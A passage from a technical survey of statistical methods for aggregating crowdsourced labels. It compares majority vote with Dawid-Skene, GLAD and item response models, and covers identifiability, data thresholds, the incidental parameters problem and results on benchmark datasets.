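With one rating per item, no two raters judge the same item. An expert and a guesser both say "yes" about half the time, so the ratings give no way to tell them apart.

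When the classes are unequal, an analyst can estimate a rater's accuracy from how often the rater says "yes", but only if the one-coin assumption holds. If 80% of the true answers are "yes", a one-coin rater with accuracy p says "yes" on a share 0.2 + 0.6p of the items, and the analyst can solve for p. Gao and Zhou use this relation to find a starting point for EM. However, the formula would assign an accuracy of 100% to a rater who ignores the items and says "yes" 80% of the time.

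With two ratings per item, raters can be compared. Call 2p − 1 a rater's edge: it is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a guesser and negative for someone who is usually wrong. Define the agreement score of two raters as the share of their common items on which they agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the expected score is

(2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1),

the product of their edges. One pair reveals only the product. A score of 0.32 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, in either order, and it also fits two raters who are both right 78% of the time.

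Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show that if all but two raters are guessers, no amount of data can separate the two. Three raters with non-zero edges are enough, as long as the edges of the whole crowd add up to more than zero. Suppose A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65, and so edges of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Their expected agreement scores are 0.32 for A and B, 0.24 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying A's two scores and dividing by the third cancels the edges of B and C:

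(A's edge)² = 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.12 = 0.64.

A's edge is therefore 0.8 and A's accuracy 0.9. The same calculation for the others gives 0.4 and 0.3.

Two ratings per item are enough to estimate a separate weight for each rater if the pairs rotate, so that A and B rate some items, B and C rate others, and C and A rate the rest. Some designs don't allow separate weights. For example, if every item goes to one staff member and one freelancer, doubling every staff member's edge and halving every freelancer's leaves all the expected scores unchanged. The analyst can then rank the staff against each other and the freelancers against each other, but can't tell which group is better, which matters when a staff member and a freelancer disagree.

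### How much overlap the triangle needs

With real data, the scores contain sampling error. If B and C share 25 items, the standard error of their score is about 0.2, which is larger than the score itself. The expected result is 14 agreements and 11 disagreements. Holding the other two scores at their true values, small changes in that count have large effects:

| Agreements between B and C, out of 25 | Score | Estimated accuracy of A |
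|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 14 | 0.12 | 90% |
| 13 | 0.04 | 119% |
| 12 | −0.04 | no solution |

About 27% of the time, B and C disagree more often than they agree, and the formula has no solution. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the score takes about 1,100 shared items.

Few datasets contain pairs of raters with that much overlap. If two raters each judge R items picked at random from N, they share about R²/N items on average. With 1,000 items and 30 ratings per rater, that average is 0.9. Bonald and Combes used a web-search test set of 2,653 items in which the average rater labelled 88, so two such raters would share about three.

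Their theorems show that, to estimate every rater's edge to within ε, the number of items two raters share must grow in proportion to 1/(a⁴ε²), where a measures the edges of the best raters available for comparison. If those raters' accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.6, a falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the required number of shared items rises sixteenfold. No method can avoid this growth, and their method matches it up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

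Practical methods combine a rater's comparisons with everyone who judged the same items, rather than relying on a single triangle. Each rater has R(L − 1) such comparisons, or 60 in the dataset of 1,000 items. Adding a third rating per item raises the cost by half but triples the number of comparisons, because each item then has three pairs of raters instead of one.

### When identifying the expert pays off

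Better estimates of rater accuracy help only if they make the labels more accurate. With two ratings per item, the rater with the larger weight decides every disagreement. If the raters' accuracies are 0.9 and 0.7, breaking ties at random gives the right answer 80% of the time, while always following the better rater gives 90% and always following the worse one gives 70%. Weighting therefore beats random tie-breaking if it picks the better rater more than half the time.

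With three ratings, the bar is higher because majority vote is a stronger rival. If all three raters are better than chance, weights change an answer only when one rater outweighs the other two combined. In the earlier panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, following the expert is right 90% of the time and majority vote 79.2%. Suppose an analyst picks one rater to follow and that the pick is the true expert with probability c. A wrong pick means following a rater with accuracy 0.6, so the analyst beats majority vote only if

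0.9c + 0.6(1 − c) > 0.792,

which requires c to be greater than 0.64.

When the expert's lead is smaller, picking the expert correctly gains less, and the pick must be right more often to help overall. In the table below, the other two raters always have accuracy 0.6. The last column gives the chance that the best rater scores highest when each rater answers ten gold items and ties are broken at random.

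| Accuracy of the best rater | Gain over majority vote from following that rater | Share of correct picks needed | Share achieved with ten gold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.8 points | 64% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 5.6 points | 72% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 3.0 points | 80% | 63% |
| 0.70 | 0.4 points | 96% | 53% |

Ten gold items are plenty for the first panel, barely enough for the second and too few for the other two. Log-odds weights are less risky than always following the top scorer, because they keep the majority vote when scores are close. But a rater who leads by a few gold items can still overrule the other two raters.

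### A threshold for L and R

Karger and colleagues found a simple condition for when the ratings contain enough information about the raters. They assign items at random, with the same L for every item and the same R for every rater, and describe the crowd by

q = E[(2p − 1)²],

the average squared edge. (This q is a property of the whole crowd and has nothing to do with the probabilities qᵢ(k) in the EM formulas.) It is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if everyone is perfect. The threshold is

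(L − 1)(R − 1)q² = 1.

The threshold is roughly where the signal and the noise are the same size. The signal is a rater's average agreement score with other raters, which is a product of two edges and so is typically about q. The noise is the amount that chance alone moves an average of (L − 1)R comparisons, which is about 1/√((L − 1)R).

Karger and colleagues prove error bounds for their algorithm above the threshold, given enough items. In their simulations below the threshold, the error grew with each further round, so it was best to stop after one round, which is essentially majority vote. They saw similar behaviour with EM but didn't prove it.

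If all raters have the same accuracy, these are the smallest values of R that pass the threshold:

| Accuracy | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 41 | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 627 | 314 | 158 | 71 |

The number of ratings needed per rater depends most on the crowd's accuracy. At three ratings per item, supporting separate weights takes 21 ratings per rater if the crowd is right 70% of the time, and 314 if it is right 60% of the time. Finding the good raters therefore takes the most ratings on hard tasks, where an analyst would most like to find them.

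The formula predicted the simulations well. With 1,000 items, q = 0.3 and L equal to R, the threshold is 4.3 ratings per item, and the algorithm began to beat majority vote at five. With real people, the formula underestimated how many ratings were needed. Karger and colleagues had 28 online workers judge which of two colours was closer to a third, for 50 sets of colours, and then simulated smaller samples of ratings. The estimated q of 0.175 put the threshold at about five ratings per item, but the algorithm didn't beat majority vote until about eight.

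The threshold also applies only to particular algorithms, not to what can be learned from the ratings. *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2017) studies belief propagation, a method that passes probabilities back and forth between items and raters. It averages over all the accuracies a rater could have, taking into account how common each is in the crowd, rather than committing to one. When there is little data on each rater, that average stays close to the crowd's typical accuracy, so the votes get nearly equal weight.

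Ok and colleagues prove that, as the number of items grows, this method does at least as well as majority vote and the algorithm of Karger and colleagues, both above and below the threshold. At R = 1 it reduces to majority vote, which is the best possible method in that case because we can't learn anything about individual raters from the data.

The proof assumes that the analyst knows how accuracy varies across the crowd. In simulations with 200 items, estimating this from the ratings worked almost as well as knowing it. Below the threshold, belief propagation's advantage over majority vote shrank as the data became sparser. With such data, belief propagation is safe to use but is unlikely to improve much on majority vote.

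### Why passing the threshold may bring no gain

The threshold concerns whether we can learn the raters' accuracies from the data, not whether knowing them would help. For example, two very different crowds can both have q = 0.16 and therefore the same threshold. In one, every rater has accuracy 0.7, while in the other, 16% of raters are perfect and the rest guess.

With three ratings per item, majority vote is right 78.4% of the time in the crowd of equals, and no weights can improve on that. In the mixed crowd, majority vote is right only 61.9% of the time. Someone who knew which raters were perfect would be wrong only when all three raters were guessers and the final guess was also wrong, which has probability ½ × 0.84³. They would therefore be right 70.4% of the time, 8.5 percentage points more than majority vote.

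Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, measure this difference for large panels. With the best weights, the error rate falls roughly as e^(−L×I), where

I = −average of ln(2√(p(1−p))).

For majority vote, a smaller number J takes the place of I:

J = −min over t of the average of ln(pt + (1−p)/t), with t between 0 and 1.

I and J are equal only when all raters are equally accurate. If half the raters have accuracy 0.9 and half 0.6, then I is 0.266 and J is 0.168, so majority vote needs about 58% more ratings per item than weighted voting to reach the same small error rate. If the accuracies are 0.75 and 0.65, it needs only about 8% more. These figures describe large panels, but they show how quickly the benefit of weighting shrinks as raters become more similar in accuracy.

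Gao and colleagues also show that estimated weights achieve the best rate if the average error in the logarithms of the estimated probabilities is small compared with I. For raters with accuracy 0.7, I is only 0.087. Even with gold items, reducing the typical error in ln(1−p) to 0.087 takes about 300 ratings per rater, and the theorem requires a much smaller error.

Raters can also differ in skill across the whole dataset even when those on a typical panel are similar. Majority vote remains the best rule for a panel of three similar raters, even if other panels include experts and guessers.

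### What the convergence theorems require

The proofs that EM is optimal are sound, but they assume far more data than most projects have. Software documentation and papers sometimes cite them to justify the Dawid-Skene model.

Gao and Zhou analyse the one-coin version. They prove that the share of wrong labels falls exponentially with the number of raters, and that no method can improve on the form of the exponent. They also show that the estimated accuracies are about as precise as if the analyst had known every item's true label. Their theorem assumes that every rater judges every item and that one class is more common than the other. It also requires the number of items to be at least the square of the number of raters times the logarithm of the number of items, which is about 117,000 items for 100 raters. A further condition restricts the limits that keep estimates away from 0 and 1.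 If every rater has accuracy 0.7, meeting all the conditions requires more than 10 million items, each judged by at least 130 raters.

The guarantee of Karger and colleagues holds for sparse tables but has large constants. For a crowd with q = 0.16, guaranteeing 90% accuracy takes about 600 ratings per item. If all the raters in that crowd have accuracy 0.7, a majority vote of nine reaches the same accuracy. The proof also requires enough items that the raters and items around any one item form a tree, with no loops through which errors could return. At L = 3 and R = 30, the theorem's bound requires about 91 million items to keep the chance of a loop below 1% for just two rounds of the algorithm. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the required number is "quite large", but they found that the algorithm performed as predicted with 1,000 items.

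Full confusion matrices need even more data. Zhang and colleagues start EM from estimates made by comparing three groups of raters, a method related to the triangle calculation, and prove that one round of EM then gives near-optimal results. The number of items required grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so going from two classes to five multiplies it by about 98 if everything else stays the same. It also grows with the inverse square of the rarest class's share and the inverse thirteenth power of a measure of how well the groups tell the classes apart. For the one-coin model, the corresponding condition doesn't depend on the class shares, and the inverse thirteenth power becomes an inverse sixth power. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the one-coin model is more robust.

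Ok and colleagues prove the strongest result, that no method can label a larger share of items correctly than belief propagation. This result holds as the number of items goes to infinity, if L exceeds a constant that depends on R and the crowd. They don't give the constant's value, and they describe smaller L as an open problem.

All of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and simulations show that estimated weights often work with much less data. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 raters and 1,000 items, with about 20 ratings per item and 200 per rater. Majority vote got 18.9% of the items wrong, while the Dawid-Skene model got 7.6% wrong, whether they started EM from their own estimates or from the majority vote. That dataset is far above the threshold, and its raters differ a lot in quality.

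Bonald and Combes simulated a less favourable crowd, in which half the raters had accuracy 0.65 and half guessed. Each rater judged about 250 of 1,000 items. Majority vote was wrong on 29.8% of items, and a vote with the best possible weights was wrong on 22.7%. EM, started from good initial estimates, came within a fraction of a percentage point of that lower error rate. Three other methods of estimating weights were wrong on 37% to 40% of items, so even with 250 ratings per rater, whether weighting helped depended on the algorithm.

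Bonald and Combes had to remove every rater with fewer than ten labels before comparing methods on real data. Otherwise, none of the methods they tested consistently matched majority vote. They note that the theory always assumes raters have judged enough items. It also assumes that the noise model is correct, and Gao and Zhou give an example with two kinds of item where the model is wrong.

### Estimating from the ratings how much raters differ

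An analyst can't compute q, because it depends on the raters' unknown accuracies, but the ratings bound it. The average agreement score over all pairs estimates the square of the average edge. Suppose pairs of raters agree on 58% of their common items. The average score is then 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, and the average edge is 0.4. If no rater is worse than chance, q must lie between 0.16, when all raters are equal, and 0.4, when 40% are perfect and the rest guess. At L = 3, this puts the threshold between 5 and 21 ratings per rater. A dataset with R = 30 exceeds the threshold in either case, although the many raters with fewer ratings than average may not.

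To check whether the raters differ enough to matter, the analyst can average each rater's agreement scores with everyone who judged the same items. These averages will vary by chance even if all the raters are identical. In the dataset with 100 raters and R = 30, their standard deviation is about 0.14 if everyone has accuracy 0.7.

If half the raters have accuracy 0.9 and the rest guess, the standard deviation rises to about 0.21. With 100 raters that increase is easy to detect, although a cut-off halfway between the two groups would still misclassify about one rater in nine. If the accuracies are 0.75 and 0.65, the standard deviation stays at 0.14 to two decimal places. The ratings are then not enough to tell that the raters differ, let alone which ones are better, and majority vote loses little by weighting them equally.

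## Deciding whether to model item difficulty

An analyst has to estimate an item's difficulty from that item's own ratings, so adding items to the dataset doesn't help. Three ratings give only a rough estimate, even if the analyst already knows the item's true answer and the ability of everyone who judged it. In the one-parameter item response model, where rater j is right on item i with probability σ(aⱼ − dᵢ), the standard error of the difficulty estimate is then about 1/√(L × p(1−p)). This is the earlier formula for a rater's weight with L in place of R. If the raters are right 70% of the time on this item, the standard error is 1.26 with three ratings, 0.69 with ten and 0.31 with fifty. The same raters would be right 89% of the time on an item whose difficulty was 1.26 lower, and 40% of the time on one whose difficulty was 1.26 higher.

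### Difficulty estimates from three votes

The estimates get worse when the answer is unknown too. Suppose three equally able raters judge a yes-or-no item, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and p is the raters' chance of being right on this item, somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If all three agree, the probability of their votes is ½(p³ + (1−p)³), which is largest at p = 1. If they split two to one, it is

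½(p²(1−p) + p(1−p)²) = ½p(1−p),

which is largest at p = 0.5. Maximum likelihood can therefore reach only two conclusions about an item: everyone gets it right, or everyone is guessing.

Now suppose that all the items are equally hard and the raters are right 70% of the time on each. They will agree on 37% of the items, which the model will treat as perfectly easy, and split on the other 63%, which it will treat as so hard that raters can only guess. It will assign 100% probability to the unanimous answers, of which 93% are right, and 50% to the majority answers on the split items, of which 70% are right. A larger dataset would produce the same two groups in the same proportions.

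A prior on difficulty, like the one Whitehill and colleagues used in GLAD, prevents these extremes by keeping each estimate near a typical value. With only three votes per item, though, the prior strongly influences the estimates, and the analyst needs some basis for choosing it.

### The incidental parameters problem

Statisticians have known about this kind of failure since Neyman and Scott's *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (1948), which distinguished structural parameters from incidental ones. A structural parameter affects an unlimited number of observations as the data grow, while an incidental parameter affects only a few, and new data bring new incidental parameters. Estimates of the incidental parameters are expected to be imprecise, but Neyman and Scott showed that these parameters can also make the estimates of the structural ones inaccurate, however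 much data there is.

In their example, an instrument measures many different quantities, L times each. The quantities are incidental parameters, and the instrument's error variance, σ², is structural. Maximum likelihood estimates each quantity by the average of its own readings, then estimates σ² from the squared distances between the readings and those averages. But an average lies closer to its own readings than the true value does. With two readings, each is half the gap from their average, so the estimated variance is a quarter of the squared gap. The expected squared gap is 2σ², so the estimate settles at σ²/2. In general it settles at

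σ² × (L − 1)/L,

which is two-thirds of the true value for three readings and nine-tenths for ten. Measuring more quantities doesn't help.

Dividing by L − 1 instead of L easily fixes the problem here. Neyman and Scott called this true "but beside the point", because maximum likelihood doesn't make the correction itself and the right correction may be hard to find in other models.

Something similar happens to rater abilities when every item has its own difficulty. Suppose raters A and B judge the same gold items and have abilities 2 and 1 in the one-parameter model. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to compare them, because an extreme enough difficulty explains either result. When exactly one of them is right, it is A with probability σ(2 − 1) = 73%, whatever the item's difficulty. If the analyst estimates abilities and difficulties together, maximum likelihood places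 the difficulty of each such item halfway between the two abilities. Matching the 73% then requires half the estimated gap in ability to be 1, so the estimated gap is 2, double the true gap, even with unlimited gold items. With L ratings per item, the gap between raters of similar ability is overestimated by a factor of about L/(L − 1), which is 1.5 for three ratings.

*Understanding Bias in Nonlinear Panel Models* (Arellano and Hahn, 2006) describes the same problem in economic data that follow many people over a few years. Errors in the estimates for individual people bias the estimates of the shared parameters, usually by an amount roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of observations per person. Even if T grows as fast as the number of people, the usual confidence intervals stay centred on the wrong value. In ratings data, items usually outnumber ratings per item by hundreds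 to one, so adding items mostly makes the analyst more certain of a biased estimate.

Rater parameters can be incidental too. If the same 100 raters judge a growing set of items, R grows and their accuracies are structural. On an open platform where new raters keep arriving and judge five items each, a rater's accuracy is as incidental as an item's difficulty. Having each rater judge more items fixes this at little cost, whereas raising L from 3 to 10 more than triples the cost of labeling.

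Chamberlain's *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* gives two remedies. The first is to use only comparisons from which the incidental parameters drop out, as difficulty did from the 73%. Converting that share to log-odds gives the correct gap of 1. This remedy requires knowing which rater was right, so it works on gold items but not on ordinary ones. The second is a random-effects model, which gives the incidental parameters a shared distribution and can work without known answers.

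### When difficulty changes the answer

Some users of a difficulty model don't need accurate difficulties. GLAD multiplies the weight of every vote on an item by the item's ease, so on a yes-or-no item with even prior odds, ease can change the most likely answer only by changing the estimates of the raters' abilities. If a rater with ability 2 says yes and two with ability 1.2 say no, the log-odds of "yes" are −0.4 times the ease. The most likely answer is no at any ease, but its probability is 77% at ease 3 and 55% at ease 0.5.

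This protection depends on the even prior. If 60% of all true answers are yes, the prior adds 0.41 to the log-odds. The same item is then still labelled no at ease 3 (−0.8), but yes at ease 0.5 (+0.2). The model therefore tends to assign hard items to the more common class.

Item ease can also change which answer wins when there are more than two classes. If errors are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers, each vote has weight aⱼ × eᵢ + ln(K − 1), and the second term doesn't depend on ease. On a five-way choice, one rater with ability 3 loses to two raters with ability 1 who agree at ease 1 (4.4 against 4.8), but beats them at ease 2 (7.4 against 6.8).

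The one-parameter item response model gives no such protection, even with two classes and even odds, because it subtracts difficulty from each vote separately and the larger side therefore loses more. Here are the same three raters again, with abilities 2, 1.2 and 1.2, and the first one dissenting:

| Difficulty | Weight of the dissenter | Combined weight of the other two | Probability that the dissenter is right |
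|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 75% |

The answer flips at a difficulty of 0.4, a small distance compared with the standard error of 1.26. At 1.5, the two weaker raters are 43% accurate, so the model counts their votes as evidence against the answer they gave. If all three raters had agreed at that difficulty, their weights would have summed to −0.1, and the model would have chosen the answer nobody gave. This doesn't happen often, because a unanimous vote normally produces a low difficulty estimate.

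A random-effects model averages over the item's possible difficulties instead of picking one. Suppose difficulties across the dataset follow a bell curve centred on 0. The dissenter then has a 45% chance of being right if the curve's standard deviation is 0.5, and a 54% chance if it is 1. The label depends on this standard deviation, a single structural parameter estimated from all the items, and its probability is suitably close to 50%. Wullschleger and colleagues estimate a shared distribution of this kind, but they still plug in one value for each item's difficulty when they infer the answers.

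### How well the item parameters can be recovered

Wullschleger and colleagues tested whether item response models can recover their parameters without an answer key. On six crowdsourced datasets, they fitted each model twice, once with the true answers and once with inferred ones, and correlated the two sets of estimates.

Rater ability was recovered well on every dataset except CIFAR10N, a set of photographs with three labels each. Difficulty was recovered less well, and the results varied more between datasets. Correlations were lower still for discrimination, and the guessing parameter was the hardest to recover. One would expect this order from the amount of data, since each rater's ability is estimated from a whole row of the ratings table, while all of an item's parameters are estimated from the few ratings in one column.

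Item difficulty can be hard to estimate even with many ratings per item if the raters are nearly always right. CIFAR10H has about 51 labels for each photograph, yet the two- and three-parameter models recovered difficulty poorly there. Its raters average 95% accuracy, so a typical photograph has only two or three wrong labels, which leaves little variation in difficulty to measure.

Even a high correlation in this test would not prove that the difficulty estimates are accurate. On any item where the inferred answer is correct, both fits use the same pattern of right and wrong ratings, so they share its sampling error. If two of three raters made a mistake on an easy photograph, the fit with the answer key would also give it a high difficulty. The test measures only the error added by not knowing the answers, and misses the error from having just three or five ratings per item. The inferred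 labels compared well with those of simpler models, but this can happen even when the difficulty estimates are poor.

Wullschleger and colleagues also simulated ratings from a two-parameter model, so that its assumptions held exactly, and used the fitted parameters to help train a classifier. This beat other ways of learning from the ratings only when each item had enough of them. They suspect that discrimination was too hard to estimate with fewer ratings.

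Simulations by Whitehill and colleagues seem to support modeling difficulty even when raters are few. With 4 to 20 raters per image, GLAD's lead over majority vote was largest at the low end of that range. But every simulated rater judged 2,000 images, so there was plenty of data for estimating ability, and GLAD's priors were the same distributions used to generate the abilities and difficulties. Real projects rarely have either advantage.

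Results on real datasets sorted by L are mixed. Singer and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. On yes-or-no datasets with at least ten ratings per item, GLAD scored 81.3% and majority vote 80.1%. With fewer than five, GLAD scored 73.2% and majority vote 78.6%, but that group has only two datasets. On three sparse datasets with more classes, GLAD scored 76.1% and majority vote 72.1%. Dawid-Skene, which has no difficulty parameters, did better than GLAD in all three groups. GLAD models rater ability as well as item difficulty, and majority vote models neither, so the gaps between them can't be attributed to difficulty alone.

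### The cost of leaving out real differences

Leaving difficulty out is an assumption as well, and it can be an expensive one. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters who each judged 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. (They state that good raters outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but majority vote would make almost no mistakes with such a crowd. The errors fit the reverse ratio, about two good raters in 50.)

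Dawid-Skene did worse because it averages each rater's accuracy over easy and hard images. A good rater is right on 97.5% of all images and a bad one on 77%, which gives weights of 3.66 and 1.21, or about 3 to 1. On the hard images, the only ones whose labels are in doubt, the correct weights are 2.94 and 0.16, or about 18 to 1. At 3 to 1, the bad raters can still outvote the two good ones. GLAD estimates ability mainly from the hard images, because under its model almost any rater is right on an easy one. It had 50 ratings per image from which to estimate which images were hard.

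Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, argue that assuming all items are equally difficult brings little statistical advantage. Their model lets every rater have a different accuracy on every item, as long as the ranking of raters is the same on every item, the ranking of items by difficulty is the same for every rater, and nobody is worse than chance. They weight each mistake by the raters' average value of (2p − 1)² on that item, where p is a rater's probability of being correct, so a mistake on an item where everyone guesses adds nothing to the error. In the worst case, no method can push this error below a constant times 1/L. That floor applies even if all the items are equally hard, and adding items doesn't lower it. They prove that, under their model, one method's error exceeds the floor by at most a factor of about the squared logarithm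 of the number of items.

The theorem is less reassuring for sparse data. For 1,000 items the squared logarithm is 48, so with three ratings per item the error bound is 16 times an unspecified constant. The largest possible error is 1, so the bound is informative only if that constant is below 1/16. Shah and colleagues also don't know an efficient way to compute the method the theorem covers. They prove that, even when all the true answers are known, the average squared error in the estimated accuracies can't fall below a constant times 1/L in the worst case. This is another instance of the incidental parameters problem.

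### A wrong model with plenty of data

Their model also excludes the important case in which different raters are good at different things. Gao and Zhou analyse an example devised by Nihar Shah, with two types of item. Half the raters are right 80% of the time on type 1 and guess on type 2, while the other half do the reverse. Every rater judges every item, and only about √m of the m items are type 2.

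Suppose 50 type 1 experts and 50 type 2 experts label 10,000 items, of which 100 are type 2. Each expert is right 80% of the time on items of their own type and guesses on the rest. The one-coin version of Dawid-Skene correctly estimates that the type 1 experts are right on about 80% of all items and the type 2 experts on about 50%. It therefore gives the type 2 experts almost no weight, even on the type 2 items, where only they do better than chance, and it gets about 50 of those 100 items wrong. Majority vote counts everyone equally on every item, so the guesses cancel out on average, and it makes only about 6 errors in the whole dataset.

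Adding raters widens majority vote's advantage over Dawid-Skene. Gao and Zhou prove that majority vote's error rate with n raters is at most e^(−n/25), with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. For Dawid-Skene, they prove that in large enough tables with m items, the error rate is at least 1/(8√m) with probability at least 0.3. Adding raters doesn't lower this bound.

The mistake is assuming that a rater has the same accuracy on all items, which statisticians call misspecification. The problem isn't overfitting, because the model has only 100 accuracies to estimate from a million ratings, and it estimates them almost perfectly. A difficulty parameter wouldn't fix this, because type 2 items are hard for one group and easy for the other, while a single difficulty makes an item harder or easier for everyone. Gao and Zhou suggest estimating each rater's type along with the labels, but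 leave open whether that would come with any guarantee. It would also add parameters, so overfitting could again be a problem in a smaller table.

### Telling the two failures apart

A model that is less accurate than majority vote on gold items may have too many parameters (overfitting) or the wrong ones (misspecification). Overfitting requires more ratings or fewer free parameters, while misspecification requires a different model structure.

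One check is to split the items at random, fit the model to each half and compare the estimated rater accuracies. If the accuracies differ widely, the model is fitting noise. In the example with two types, both halves would give the same accuracies to within about a percentage point, and the labels for type 2 would still be wrong. Stable estimates combined with poor labels suggest that the model is misspecified. Checking item difficulties this way requires splitting each item's ratings, which takes far more than three ratings per item.

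Simulation can also expose overfitted difficulties. The analyst fits a model without difficulty, simulates ratings from it with the same ratings missing as in the real data, and then fits the difficulty model to the simulated ratings. Any spread in the resulting difficulties is noise, since the simulated items were all equally hard. If the difficulties fitted to the real data are no more spread out than these, they give no reason to include difficulty.

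The opposite question is whether a model without difficulty is missing something real, and the pattern of votes can sometimes answer it. Take the earlier example of raters who are right 90% of the time on half the items and guess on the rest. With three ratings per item, 49% of the items will be unanimous. But a crowd that is right 78% of the time on every item also produces 49%. Three votes can only be unanimous or split, so a single accuracy can always match the data. Adding a fourth rating gives three possible patterns, and now the two crowds differ:

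| Votes | All items equal, accuracy 78% | Half easy, half guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| 3–1 | 44.9% | 39.8% |
| 2–2 | 17.3% | 21.2% |

With 1,000 items, the difference in even splits is about three standard errors, which is enough to show that difficulty varies but far too little to tell which items are hard. Gold items need only three ratings each to settle whether difficulty varies. 100 of them would measure the mixed crowd's accuracy to within about three points, enough to distinguish its true value of 70% from the 78% that agreement between raters implies.

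Specialised groups of raters are harder to detect. In the example with two types, type 2 makes up only 1% of the items, so two type 2 experts agree on 50.2% of items across the whole dataset, compared with 50% for two guessers. The experts can be detected on individual items, because the 50 of them split about 40 to 10 on a typical type 2 item, which almost never happens among guessers. With three ratings per item, this pattern isn't visible, so the analyst needs gold items of each type.

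## What comparisons on real datasets show

Since 2013, several groups have run the main aggregation methods on ratings from real people and scored them against known answers. Dawid-Skene has beaten majority vote more often than not, even on some data with three ratings per item. But its gains range from nothing to more than ten points, and on one large, sparse dataset it did worse than majority vote.

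### The first shared benchmark

*SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013) brought together ten public datasets because most practitioners still used majority vote and it was unclear whether they should. On the seven yes-or-no datasets, with no gold items, majority vote averaged 79.2% accuracy. GLAD and a one-coin model, which each have a single parameter per rater, did slightly worse, at 78.7% and 77.2%. Dawid-Skene, which has a full confusion matrix for each rater, did better, at 82.2%.

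On two of the seven datasets, no method improved on majority vote. In one, raters judged which of two events came first, and majority vote was already right 93.9% of the time. In the other, 150 raters judged whether 100 online job offers were spam. Majority vote was right on only 66% of these, so there was plenty of room for improvement, but each rater had judged only about 15 items. Sheshadri and Lease suggest that the dataset was too small for the models to learn from.

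### Gains with three ratings per item

In 2017, Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets. The table gives their results on three of the datasets, in percent. F1 combines the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are true. It matters for the product data because only about one pair in eight is a match, so answering "no" every time would be about 88% accurate but have an F1 of zero.

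| Task | L | Majority vote | One-coin | GLAD | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching products, accuracy | 3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.7 |
| Matching products, F1 | 3 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 71.6 |
| Relevance of documents, accuracy | 4.9 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 53.6 | 61.3 |
| Adult content of websites, accuracy | 8.4 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |

Dawid-Skene had its largest gain on the product data, which have the fewest ratings per item. Each method's accuracy and F1 together give a rough count of its errors. Majority vote found about 620 of the 1,101 true matches and added about 380 false ones. The one-coin model cut the false matches to about 20 but found only about 520 true ones. Dawid-Skene found about 660 true matches and added about 90 false ones.

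Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to how people compare products. Raters can reject a pair after seeing one difference, but must check every feature to confirm a match, so they are much better at recognising pairs that differ. Unlike a single accuracy, a confusion matrix can represent this asymmetry.

On the relevance data, the one-coin model did six points worse than majority vote, while Dawid-Skene did seven points better. Too many parameters can't explain the one-coin model's poor result, since it has fewer than Dawid-Skene. GLAD came close to majority vote but took 97 minutes to run, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid-Skene.

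The website results deserve little weight because every method scored about 36%, although the average rater was right 65% of the time. On a smaller set of website ratings, Sheshadri and Lease found that majority vote was right 88% of the time. The low scores could mean that the reference answers are unreliable or that weak raters supplied most of the votes.

The fifth dataset has numbers instead of classes. Thirty-eight raters scored the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The plain mean was off by 12.0 points on average. A model that estimates a separate error variance for each rater was off by 12.2, and two other weighting methods by 13.9 and 16.4. Weighting did not help here even though the raters differed in quality and each had given about 184 ratings. Economists have had similar experience with averaging forecasts, but this is a single dataset.

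### One rating per item, and the use of gold items

Zheng and colleagues also reduced the product data to one randomly chosen rating per pair. Bayesian classifier combination, a version of Dawid-Skene with priors, then labelled every pair as different and scored an F1 of zero. With all three ratings, it had the highest accuracy of the methods they tested, at 93.8%. When no two raters judge the same pair, a model in which there are no matches and every "yes" is an error can fit the data well. Majority vote keeps the single rating as the label, so it finds some matches.

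Using gold items to improve the estimates of the raters made little difference to most methods. For the tweet data, every rater had taken a qualification test of 20 items with known answers. For the other datasets, Zheng and colleagues simulated a test by drawing 20 of each rater's actual answers at random, with repeats, and marking them. Dawid-Skene's accuracy changed by −0.1 points on the tweets, +0.3 on the products, +0.1 on the relevance data and +1.2 on the websites. Most other methods changed by similarly small amounts, and two of the three methods tested on the numeric data got worse.

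However, the test scores served only as starting values, which later rounds of the algorithm could overwrite. The experiment therefore shows that a better start rarely matters, but it doesn't test how well weights fixed by gold items would do. The main exception was the one-coin model on the relevance data, where it improved by seven points to 55.2%, slightly better than majority vote. Its earlier poor result there was at least partly due to a bad starting point.

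### Many classes and few ratings

Wullschleger and colleagues ran a newer comparison on six datasets, four of which have ten or more classes, using two forms of their item response models. The plain form spreads errors evenly over the wrong answers. The combined form adds a confusion pattern for each rater, with priors that pull the estimates towards shared values. The table shows F1 (from 0 to 1), averaged over classes, for the versions with one difficulty parameter per item. Spread is the standard deviation of the raters' accuracies, in percentage points.

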